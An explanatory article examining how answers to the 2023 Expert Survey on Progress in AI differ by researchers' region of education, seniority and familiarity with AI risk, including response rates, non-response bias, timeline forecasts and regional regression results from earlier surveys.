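# Group differences in the 2023 survey of AI researchers: region, seniority and familiarity with AI risk

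## The 2023 survey and the answers that are compared

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a questionnaire about the future of AI that 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times since 2016. The 2023 edition is known mainly for its forecast of an even chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, and for its median estimate of a 5% chance that such machines turn out extremely badly for humanity, such as by causing human extinction.

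Both figures summarize answers from people who disagree a good deal. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) also compared respondents' answers by the continent where they took their undergraduate degree, by seniority, by whether they worked in academia or industry, and by how much thought they had already given to the arrival of human-level AI or to its social impacts. A gap between two of these groups is hard to interpret without knowing which question they answered, how many people in each group saw it, and how the whole sample answered.

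### Who received the survey

The team collected the names of authors who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the project's own page on the survey, reports that the team found email addresses for 20,066 people, or 92% of the list. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Some groups replied at higher rates than others. Publishing at one of these venues was the only requirement, so the team invited doctoral students with one co-authored paper as well as heads of laboratories, but not engineers who built large models at companies and published nothing.

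Before the main mailing, the team ran a pilot on two random batches of 1,003 addresses, offering payment to one batch and nothing to the other. Based on the pilot's response rates, they then offered everyone $50. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, as Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. Sources differ on the survey's dates, but not by enough to matter. The journal article dates the whole exercise from 5 to 24 October 2023, while AI Impacts' survey page dates the start of the pilot to 11 October.

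To fit in more questions, the team showed most of them to only a random fraction of respondents, between 5% and 50%. This is why some questions have far fewer answers than others. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so the uneven numbers were not caused by people skipping questions, as some critics thought. Because the team assigned questions at random, the people who answered a given question should resemble the full set of respondents.

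The design makes comparisons between groups harder, though, because some questions received far fewer answers than others. A group that makes up a tenth of the respondents would give about 270 answers to the one outcome question that nearly everybody received, about 170 to the main timing question, fewer than 80 to the question about automating all occupations, and about 65 to the least-asked of the extinction questions. A real difference of moderate size could easily go unnoticed among 65 people, so a finding of "no difference" is weaker evidence when fewer people answered the question.

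### The two timing questions

Respondents gave dates for human-level AI under one of two descriptions. The first is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. They were also asked to assume that science continues without major disruption.

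The second description, full automation of labor (FAOL), is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents first gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then thought of an existing occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, and finally gave a date for all occupations. This question did not include the instruction about undisrupted science.

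The team randomly assigned each respondent one of two framings for the timing questions and kept it the same throughout the survey. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The fixed-years framing produces later forecasts, even though the two should logically give the same result, so anyone comparing timelines between groups has to make sure that the groups contain a similar mix of the two framings.

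To combine these answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability, then averaged the curves. The average is the aggregate forecast, and the year in which it reaches 50% is the headline date. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

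For HLMI, the aggregate forecast from 1,714 responses reaches a 10% probability in 2027 and 50% in 2047. For FAOL, with 774 responses, it reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. Each 50% year is a point on an averaged curve, not the date by which half the respondents expect the event, and a minority with very early or very late dates can move it. Individual curves vary widely on both questions. The published confidence band is narrower for the 2023 forecast than for the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues caution that this is because the 2023 survey had more respondents and does not mean that their predictions converged.

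The 69-year gap between the two dates is harder to explain. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. Respondents may see the two events as less closely connected than the definitions imply, or the series of questions about specific jobs may have made them more cautious. A group's HLMI date can only be compared with another group's HLMI date, because comparing answers to the two different questions could produce an apparent difference far larger than any real difference between groups of researchers.

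### The questions about very bad outcomes

Nearly all respondents answered a question about how positive or negative they expected the overall impact of HLMI on humanity to be in the long run, assuming that HLMI will exist at some point. They divided 100% among five categories, from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

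Across 2,704 responses, the extremely bad category had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, and the extremely good category had a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Most respondents (64%) gave both categories a probability above zero. While 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, as did 58% of all respondents.

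Respondents also received one of three questions directly about extinction. The broadest was about the probability that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was limited to cases where the cause is humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. The third was the broad question with a time limit of 100 years.

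| Question | Responses | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from loss of control over AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

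The first row measures something different from the other three. Grace and colleagues note that the medians are close, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people had in mind may have involved extinction or something like it. The means differ more, at 9% for the outcome question and 14% to 19% for the extinction questions. This is surprising because the outcome question takes HLMI as given, and its worst category can include disasters other than extinction or disempowerment. Both features should make its mean higher, unless many respondents expect catastrophe from machines that fall short of HLMI. The answer format may be part of the reason. Respondents had to divide 100% among five categories, four of them milder, which probably left less for the worst one than they would have given in a separate question about extinction.

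The outcome answers and the extinction answers cannot be pooled because they are probabilities of different events under different assumptions. Almost everyone answered one question of each kind, so pooling would also count most people twice. If one group's figure came from the outcome question and another's from an extinction question, the difference in wording alone could create a gap between them.

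Combining the three extinction questions with each other is more defensible, and AI Impacts has done it in some analyses. The team assigned the versions at random, so two large groups should contain about the same mix, and comparing them is roughly fair. But the pooled figure has no clear meaning. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route should be less likely than extinction from AI advances in general, but people who were asked about loss of control gave higher answers than those who were asked the broad question.

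The table also shows how easily a median can mislead. On the broad extinction question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. On the loss-of-control question, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%. A difference of four percentage points, from just under half of respondents to just over half, doubled the median, presumably because people answer such questions in round numbers and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. When one group of researchers has a median of 5% and another has 10%, their answers may therefore be nearly alike or far apart, and readers need the mean or the full spread of answers to tell which.

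### The surveys before and after

AI Impacts and its collaborators first surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2016, and repeated the survey with the same two groups in the summer of 2022. The 2023 edition added the other four venues and kept nearly all the questions. To check whether the added venues had changed the results, Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and found opinions very similar to those of the full sample. The fourth survey went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published its results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

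| Survey | Venues | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the last row come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the December 2024 survey. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10% of them, or 2,052 people, replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

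On the broad extinction question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The change is smaller than the medians suggest, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. On the older question about long-run outcomes, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and it was still 5% in 2022 and 2023. Over the same years, the median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%.

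The HLMI date barely changed in the six years between the first two surveys. It then came forward by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and by another five years in the next fourteen months. The 2023 answers therefore record what these researchers thought in one month, while forecasts were changing quickly. If one group responded to new developments sooner than another, the gap between them could be larger in October 2023 than a year earlier or later, even if both eventually gave the same answers.

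## Checking who is in each group and who is missing

The published group comparisons use some facts that respondents reported about themselves and other facts that the team appears to have looked up in public sources for a few hundred people. A comparison may therefore use nearly all the answers to a question or only about an eighth of them.

### Where the labels come from

At the end of the survey, respondents rated, on two five-point scales, how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive and about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They then gave their workplace as industry, academia or "other", and picked the region of their undergraduate study from a list of continents. These details come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the questionnaire for the previous edition, but AI Impacts describes the 2023 questions as nearly identical.

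Only some respondents reported their years of experience. In the 2022 questionnaire, that question is in one of three blocks placed at the same point, and the team seems to have shown each person only one of them. Respondents named the AI research area they had worked in longest and gave the number of years. This figure appears as "time in field" in the published results, but it leaves out years spent in other areas. A researcher who spent ten years on robotics and then eight on language models would answer ten, not eighteen.

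The 2022 questionnaire has no question about citations, the year a PhD began, or gender. Grace and colleagues collected this information, along with region and workplace, for a random sample of 369 respondents to compare them with people who had not answered. They used their "best guesses from available public data". The results by citation count probably use the same 369 people, though Grace and colleagues do not say so. The sample is 13.3% of all respondents, so it should account for about 228 of the 1,714 HLMI answers, and the four citation groups in the HLMI comparison add up to 229.

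The PhD dates probably come from the same sample, since they have no other obvious source, but there is no published count to check this against. Time in field covers a similar number of HLMI answers (208), but the team did not look up that characteristic, so the time-in-field data more likely come from the questionnaire.

| Characteristic | Source | Answers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Region of undergraduate education | Respondent | 1,609 of 1,714 HLMI answers |
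| Workplace | Respondent | No group sizes published |
| Thought about social impacts | Respondent | 621 who had thought little, 1,113 who had thought a lot |
| Time in field | Respondent (inferred) | 208 HLMI answers |
| Citations | Public records (inferred) | 229 HLMI answers |
| Year PhD began | Public records (inferred) | No count published; at most 369 people if the inference is right |
| Gender | Public records | At most 369 people |

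Smaller groups give less precise results. The Asian group in the HLMI comparison has 624 people, and a typical citation group has 57. If individual answers vary about as much in both, the margin of error for the citation group is more than three times as wide. Public records can also be wrong. A citation count can belong to another researcher with the same name, and an old web page can list a job that someone has left.

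### What "Asia" joins together

The 2022 questionnaire listed Asia as a single option, alongside North America, South America, Africa, Oceania, Europe, "other" and "don't want to say", and did not ask about country. People who studied in China are therefore grouped with people who studied in India, Japan, South Korea or Iran, and people who studied in Turkey or Russia had to decide which continent to pick. If Asian respondents as a whole give earlier dates than North Americans, the difference could exist across the continent or come mostly from one large country, and readers can't tell which from the published groups.

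The leftover category also changes between comparisons. For HLMI timing, Grace and colleagues show 499 people from Europe separately, which leaves 72 in "other regions". For the long-run outcome of HLMI, they list only Asia, North America and "other location", so "other location" presumably consists mostly of Europeans.

The published regional comparisons group researchers only by where they did their undergraduate study, which may not be where they work now. A researcher who took a first degree in Beijing, a doctorate in Toronto and a job in London counts as Asian, and someone who graduated in Canada and now teaches in Singapore counts as North American. This grouping is useful for testing whether early education, or the culture around it, goes with different forecasts, but it is a poor way to test whether people who now work in Asia see AI differently, because it leaves out those who moved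 there later and includes those who left. AI Impacts had a rough indication of where people were when they answered, because it used their IP addresses to decide which forms of payment to offer, but the comparisons don't use that information.

The participation figures have the same ambiguity. According to the journal article, "people in Asia" responded at 84% of the average rate. In AI Impacts' FAQ on the survey's methodology, Grace gives the same figure for people who did their undergraduate study in Asia. These groups overlap but are not identical. The calculations below use Grace's definition because she led the survey and her wording is more specific.

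### Who answered and who did not

The 15% response rate is not unusual for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. To raise the response rate, they offered $50, announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. They kept the invitation vague to make it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their opinions about risk.

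The payment service did not allow some participants to receive rewards, and the invitation warned that in some countries the only option would be a donation to charity. Researchers who could not keep the money had less reason to spend 15 minutes on the survey, so interest in the subject may have had more influence on who responded in those countries.

To find out who was missing, the team looked up a random sample of 589 people who had not responded, compared them with the 369 respondents, and found four notable differences.

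| Group | Published figure | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Industry workers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | about 10% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | about 10% |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | about 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | about 13% |

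The published figures use two baselines, so the last column puts them on one scale. The lower two rows are multiplied by the 15% base rate, so 84% becomes 12.6%. The upper two rows need an extra step because they compare respondents with non-respondents, while the base rate is an average over everyone invited. If industry workers are 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, they responded at 0.61 / (0.15 × 0.61 + 0.85), or 65%, of the average rate, and 65% of 15% is just under 10%.

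All four figures are estimates from modest samples, and Grace and colleagues give no margins of error for them. If the Asian share among the 369 was about the same as among the HLMI answers, sampling error means the true value behind the 84% is probably between roughly 73% and 96%. The figure for women is even less certain because they made up about one in ten people in either sample, so the comparison involves only a few dozen women. The finding that women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, also involves only a few dozen women if it relies on the same records.

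### Correcting the total for a missing group

People who didn't respond distort an overall forecast only if they would have answered differently from those who did. The clearest case is people who studied in Asia, who responded less often and expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. Reweighting, which counts each group by its share of the people invited instead of its share of the people who answered, gives an estimate of how much this changes the headline date.

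Asia supplies 624 of the 1,609 HLMI answers with a known region, or 38.8%. If people in this group responded at 0.84 times the average rate, they made up 38.8 / 0.84, or about 46%, of those invited. Correcting for this would raise Asia's weight by 7.4 percentage points. If the overall 50% date for HLMI is treated as a weighted average of two dates 11 years apart, with Asia's the earlier, it would move about 0.8 years earlier (0.074 × 11), from 2047 to some time in 2046.

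This result is approximate for several reasons:

- The 50% date of an averaged curve is not exactly the weighted average of the groups' own 50% dates.
- The calculation ignores the 105 HLMI answers without a known region.
- With sampling error in the 84%, the shift could be anything from about 0.2 to 1.6 years, even if the 11-year gap is exactly right.
- It corrects for region alone, although a region's respondents may also differ in workplace or seniority.

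It also assumes that people from Asia who did not respond would have answered like those who did, an assumption that demographic records cannot test.

By the same reasoning, the correction to an average for any other group equals the change in the group's share multiplied by the gap between that group's average and everyone else's. Suppose women were 10% of respondents, and correcting for their lower response rate raised their share to about 14%. Even if their mean estimate of some risk were ten percentage points lower than men's, the overall mean would fall by less than half a point. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI Impacts announced the results, one reader asked for a proper weighting of the survey but expected it to have only a small effect. This arithmetic supports his expectation for region and gender.

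Respondents from Asia expected HLMI sooner and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment, so a sample with the right number of them would produce earlier forecasts and higher estimates of risk. Grace points out in the FAQ that this correction goes against critics' usual suspicion that the sample exaggerates concern about AI.

### Bias in a gap between groups

Reweighting changed the overall date but not the 11-year gap, because it only adjusts how much each group counts towards the total. Researchers in a region can respond at half the average rate and still represent that region accurately, as long as those who answered resemble those who did not. A gap between groups can be wrong only if the respondents in at least one group are unrepresentative of that group.

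Suppose, for example, that 40% of researchers in each of two regions are worried about AI. In the first region, worried researchers are one and a half times as likely to answer the survey as their colleagues, while in the second both are equally likely to answer. The survey would find 50% worried in the first region and 40% in the second, a false gap of ten points. If worried researchers were one and a half times as likely to answer in both regions, the survey would find 50% in each. The total would be ten points too high, but the comparison would correctly show no difference. Real gaps would also stay mostly intact if selection were the same in both regions. True shares of 20% and 40% would appear as 27% and 50%, so the gap would grow from 20 points to 23.

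A low response rate is therefore a bigger problem for estimating what AI researchers in general believe than for comparing two groups of them, provided that opinion affected participation about equally in both. There are two reasons to doubt that it did. The $50 was not available on the same terms in every country. The invitation also listed the team's names and affiliations, which Grace thinks people who studied in the United States were more likely to recognize than people who studied in Europe or Asia. If recognition attracted worried researchers, it would have raised the North American figures most. Since the Asian group gave the higher extinction median, this bias would make the regional gap look smaller than it is.

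Comparisons by how much respondents had thought about the future of AI are more exposed to selection bias. Interest in the subject determines which group a respondent belongs to, and it could also determine whether someone takes a survey on "the future of AI progress". Selection could then work quite differently in the two groups, because respondents who had thought a great deal about the subject may have taken the survey out of interest, while those who had hardly thought about it may have done so for the money.

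Respondents could still have differed from non-respondents in their views even if the two groups had matched perfectly on gender, region, workplace, citations and PhD dates. Among male academics in Europe with few citations, for example, those who found the future of AI alarming, or exciting, could have answered more often than the rest. The views of the 85% who did not respond are unknown, and weighting cannot recover them, because it can only substitute the answers of respondents who resemble them in public records.

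### How strong selection by opinion could be

Readers argued about this under AI Impacts' forum post. One reader, "lilly", thought that unconcerned researchers had probably ignored the survey and that a 15% response rate was too low to rule this out. She noted that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for response rates above 60% and the *BMJ* above 65%. She suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 people and paying each respondent $100. Grace replied that the team had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly doubted that the higher payment had reduced participation and asked whether the difference was statistically significant.

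Another commenter considered how much this bias could matter. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If people with that view were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, he estimated, the true share would be about 20%. He thought a threefold effect was implausible for a survey whose invitation did not mention risk. In the largest demographic differences, one group was about 1.5 times as likely to take part as another. A difference of that size would make the true share 30% if people with that view were more likely to answer, or 50% if they were less likely.

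His figures are easy to check with odds. A share of 40% corresponds to odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing by three gives 0.22, a share of 18%, and dividing by one and a half gives 0.44, a share of 31%. The calculation doesn't establish the size of the effect, which he took from the demographic differences. They are a sensible starting point, but only that, since being worried about AI could affect participation more or less than working in industry does.

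Grace first replies in the FAQ that about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. She calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least concerned, the true median would be the current 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

Grace and colleagues report that another 492 people, 15% of the 3,270 who opened the survey, left without answering anything. Grace thinks this left little room for bias, because these people could see at most three pages and only the third mentioned human extinction. In the most extreme case, where all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share of people giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall to just under 5%. Most of them probably left for ordinary reasons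 such as lack of time, so the real effect should be much smaller.

Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, and says a few wrote in to check that colleagues had received an invitation. She argues that there are too few safety researchers to matter much, since only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some people also choose not to take part because of their opinions. When the team asked non-respondents to the 2024 survey for their reasons, two of the 12 who replied mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, but 12 replies are far too few to estimate how common this is.

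Her best argument is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about those social impacts gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey out of alarm about a topic they had barely considered. This is good evidence that a committed minority did not produce the headline median. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the distribution, because so many people answer exactly 5% that moderate selection barely moves the median. On the broad extinction question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. If people with such views were one and a half times as likely to take part as others, the true share would be 37%, and the median could still be 5%.

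The argument is also about the sample as a whole, so selection could still have been stronger in one region or kind of workplace than in another. Grace acknowledges that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to measure it. If the team chose those people at random within each region and the higher payment led more of them to respond, the additional answers would show whether the difference between reluctant and willing researchers is the same in Asia as in North America.

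## Comparing timelines by region of undergraduate education

In the 2023 survey, the HLMI forecasts of people educated in Asia and those of everyone else differed by 11 years. The regional difference in the 2016 survey was 44 years, but the two figures compare different groups, and the surveys in between measured the difference in other ways.

### The 11-year gap in 2023

The 11-year figure compares 624 forecasts from people educated in Asia with 985 from people educated elsewhere (499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 in other regions). Grace and colleagues plot a separate curve for each of the four regions, showing how the average probability its respondents gave to HLMI rises over the 100 years after 2023. They note that forecasts were shorter for Asia, but do not state the year in which any curve reaches 50% or give a margin of error for the 11 years.

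The averaged curve for two groups reaches 50% somewhere between the years in which their separate curves do. The curve for the whole sample reaches 50% after 24 years, so if the gap between the groups is 11 years, the Asian curve must reach it between 13 and 24 years after 2023, and the curve for everyone else between 24 and 35 years after. Weighting the groups by size suggests about 17 and 28 years, or roughly 2040 and 2051. These are estimates, not published results.

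The 11-year gap is unlikely to be noise. The closest published guide to its precision is a test of the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities framing. After excluding the most extreme answers, Grace and colleagues found that the average date had moved 12.5 years closer, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The smaller group in that test had only about 230 people, assuming the 2022 sample was split evenly between the two framings. Both groups in the regional comparison are much larger, so its margin of error is probably no more than five years either way, although mixing the two framings adds some spread.

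The difference between framings could not have produced the regional gap. The 50% date was 34 years away in the fixed-years framing and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing, a difference larger than the regional gap. But the team assigned framings at random, so between groups of 624 and 985 people, the share who received a given framing would typically differ by only two or three percentage points, which would shift the gap by about half a year.

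In the main text of the journal article, Grace and colleagues write that respondents from Asia expected HLMI "significantly sooner" than respondents from North America, meaning that a difference so large would rarely arise by chance if the two groups held the same views. They do not give the size of this difference. The 11-year figure compares Asia with everyone else, and they report no significance test for that comparison. The figure appears in an appendix to the article, though it was among the main results in their preprint.

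### What a gap between averaged curves measures

The 11-year difference is the horizontal distance between two averaged curves where each reaches 50%. It does not measure how far apart the curves are at 10% or 90%, or how often a respondent from Asia gives an earlier date than a respondent from elsewhere.

Suppose the three members of one group are certain that HLMI will arrive in 10, 20 and 30 years respectively, while the three members of another are certain of 10, 20 and 200 years. In both groups, the averaged curve jumps to one third after 10 years and to two thirds after 20, so both reach 50% in year 20. The gap between the groups is therefore zero, even though their longest forecasts differ by 170 years.

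Real respondents are uncertain, which changes the result. The table repeats the example with people who are very unsure of their dates. Each has an exponential curve, the simplest kind of gamma curve, which is the family the survey team fitted to the answers. For instance, someone whose 50% year is 20 gives a 10% chance to the first 3 years and a 90% chance to the first 66.

| Members' own 50% dates | Group's 50% date if all are certain | Group's 50% date if all are very unsure |
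|---|---|---|
| 10, 20 and 30 years | 20 years | 17.7 years |
| 10, 20 and 200 years | 20 years | 25.5 years |

When members are unsure, a single late answer creates a gap of nearly eight years between two groups that otherwise agree. The person at 200 years in the second group adds very little probability in the first two decades, whereas the person at 30 years in the first group adds a fair amount, so the other members' probabilities have to rise further before the second group's average reaches 50%.

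An 11-year gap could have different causes. Most respondents from Asia might give somewhat earlier dates than those elsewhere. Alternatively, most people in both groups might nearly agree, while a larger minority outside Asia expects HLMI very late or never. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" answers as 100 million years, which adds a curve to the group's average that stays near zero throughout the century. If 5% of a group answered this way, the remaining 95% would have to reach an average of 52.6% before the group reached 50%. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the spread of individual answers in each region, not just the published gap.

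### The 2016 survey: 30 years and 74 years

The regional difference first attracted attention in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 survey. The aggregate forecast reached 50% after 30 years (2046) among the 68 respondents educated in Asia and after 74 years (2090) among the 64 educated in North America. Another 58 respondents were educated in Europe and 21 in other regions.

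The 2016 results also include a comparison by country, which the 2023 article does not. The 36 respondents who had studied in China reached 50% after 28 years, and the 53 who had studied in the United States reached it after 76. Those who had studied in China made up just over half of the Asian group, but they probably don't explain Asia's early date by themselves. For the Asian group as a whole to reach 50% after 30 years, the other 32 people must have reached it after roughly 32 years, still far earlier than North America. Twenty of those 32 had studied in India, too few to say much about that country alone.

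The 2016 team also ran a regression, a model that estimates how forecasts vary with one characteristic while holding the others constant. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of years until each respondent's 50% date, and the model included gender, citations, years since starting a PhD, question framing and region. The North American coefficient, measured against Asia, was 1.05 with a standard error of 0.21, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce. Because the outcome is logarithmic, the coefficient translates into a ratio. The typical North American forecast was about 2.9 times as long as the typical Asian one, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 4.3.

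Europe's coefficient was 0.52, meaning European forecasts were about 1.7 times as long as Asian ones and much shorter than North American ones. So in 2016, North America was as much an outlier for late forecasts as Asia was for early ones. Neither citations nor seniority predicted forecasts in this model.

The two groups overlapped despite the large average difference. The standard error implies that individual forecasts within a region varied by a factor of about three around their typical value. If the logarithms of the forecasts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen respondent from Asia would have given a later date than a randomly chosen North American about a quarter of the time.

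The results of other questions in the 2016 survey were more mixed. The table shows the estimated number of years until there is an even chance of automating each job, and of automating all of them.

| Automation of | Asia | Europe | North America | North America minus Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations (FAOL) | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 64.4 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 |
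| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.2 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 |

Respondents from Asia gave earlier dates than North Americans on every line, but for truck drivers the difference was less than five months. For the occupation of AI researcher, Europeans gave the earliest date by a wide margin. The groups are small (only 97 people answered the question about all occupations, which would leave around 30 from Asia), so the European result may be due to chance. The direction of the difference between Asia and North America was more consistent than its size, which was 59% of the North American waiting time for HLMI, 38% for all occupations and 4% for truck drivers.

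### The 2019 regression

Three years later, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different definition in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 and received usable forecasts from 289 of them. The survey asked about "human-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a less demanding standard than HLMI.

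Zhang and colleagues ran three regressions but did not publish a numerical 50% date for each region. Their result for Asia comes from the first and third regressions. The first included only demographic characteristics. The second included only work and background: citations, workplace, conference and familiarity with AI safety. The third included all of these plus question framing and the respondent's view of how good or bad the long-run impact would be.

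The outcome must be the logarithm of the number of years from the survey until the probability reaches 50%, although the paper describes it as the logarithm of the "year" in which this happens. The intercept of the first model is 4.208, which corresponds to a plausible wait of 67 years, while the logarithm of a calendar year such as 2060 would be about 7.6. The coefficients below can therefore be read as differences in waiting time, with negative values meaning earlier dates. Standard errors are in brackets.

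| Predictor | First model | Third model |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, compared with North America | −0.472 (0.229) | −0.495 (0.230) |
| Europe, compared with North America | −0.207 (0.273) | −0.160 (0.264) |
| Other region, compared with North America | 0.201 (0.658) | 0.178 (0.651) |
| Female or other gender | −0.369 (0.270) | −0.373 (0.290) |
| Years since undergraduate degree | −0.089 (0.077) | −0.070 (0.087) |
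| Fixed-probabilities framing | not included | −0.570 (0.195) |
| Citations (logarithm) | not included | 0.084 (0.113) |
| Works in academia | not included | 0.176 (0.177) |
| Familiarity with AI safety | not included | 0.145 (0.107) |
| Expected value of long-run impact | not included | −0.028 (0.123) |

The coefficient for Asia is −0.472. Since *e* to the power of −0.472 is 0.62, respondents from Asia expected to wait about 38% less time than North Americans with the same other characteristics (95% interval 2% to 60%). The third model, which adds framing, citations, workplace and familiarity with AI safety, gives a similar estimate of 39% (4% to 61%). This suggests that regional differences in those characteristics do not account for the gap.

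The text of the paper gives a larger figure, 49%, and attributes it to the demographic model. This looks like a mistake. The paper also describes the framing effect as 57%, which is the coefficient of −0.570 read directly as a percentage. Reading the Asian coefficient in the third model, −0.495, the same way gives 49%. This method is fairly accurate for coefficients close to zero but exaggerates large reductions. Converted correctly, the framing effect is 43% and the Asian difference is 38% or 39%.

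Zhang and colleagues also write that "only question framing significantly predicts" timelines in their third model, which appears to contradict the regional finding. Their table marks the Asian coefficient in that model as significant at the 5% level. The sentence would be correct at the stricter 1% level, which framing meets and region does not. The estimated regional difference became slightly larger when they added other variables, so the sentence is not evidence that the difference disappeared.

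A more serious reservation is that none of Zhang and colleagues' significant results would survive a Holm correction, which guards against false positives when researchers test many predictors at once. They ask anyone citing the results to mention this. With 16 predictors in the third model, the strongest result would need a p-value below about 0.003. The Asian coefficient has a p-value of about 0.03, so the 2019 survey on its own is weak evidence of a regional difference.

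The correction matters most when researchers search a long list of predictors for whatever turns up, but the 2016 survey had already pointed to a specific difference in a specific direction. The framing effect also narrowly fails the correction, even though the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys all found it and the teams assigned framings at random. A real effect can fail the correction in a sample of 289.

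None of the other characteristics had a clear relationship with forecasts. In the first model, Europeans gave somewhat earlier dates than North Americans, but the interval runs from about half the North Americans' waiting time to 39% more. The interval for women is similarly wide, which is unsurprising because 91% of the sample was male. In the second model, the only significant predictor was whether a respondent's answer on familiarity with AI safety was missing, which is hard to interpret. A technical error had left some questions out of part of the survey.

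Zhang and colleagues also contacted the 2016 respondents again, but the resulting panel is too small to show whether the same individuals still disagreed along regional lines. It contains 49 matched forecasts, and only 14% of those who replied had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply.

### Direction and size across the surveys

Grace and colleagues discuss the 2022 regional gap in only one sentence of the journal article, which states that respondents from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than respondents from North America in all three surveys (2016, 2022 and 2023). They do not give regional dates, group sizes or a test statistic for 2022. The 2022 survey had only 461 HLMI forecasts, about a quarter of the number in 2023. If the mix of regions and the spread of answers were similar in both years, the smallest gap that could pass the same test was nearly twice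 as large in 2022 as in 2023, so the 2022 gap cannot have been trivial.

| Survey | Comparison | Result for respondents from Asia |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68 from Asia, 64 from North America | 30 years, compared with 74 |
| 2016 | 36 from China, 53 from the United States | 28 years, compared with 76 |
| 2019 | Asia and North America, in a regression with 289 people | About 38% less waiting time (interval 2% to 60%) |
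| 2022 | Asia and North America | Significantly sooner, size not given |
| 2023 | 624 from Asia, 414 from North America | Significantly sooner, size not given |
| 2023 | 624 from Asia, 985 from everywhere else | 11 years sooner |

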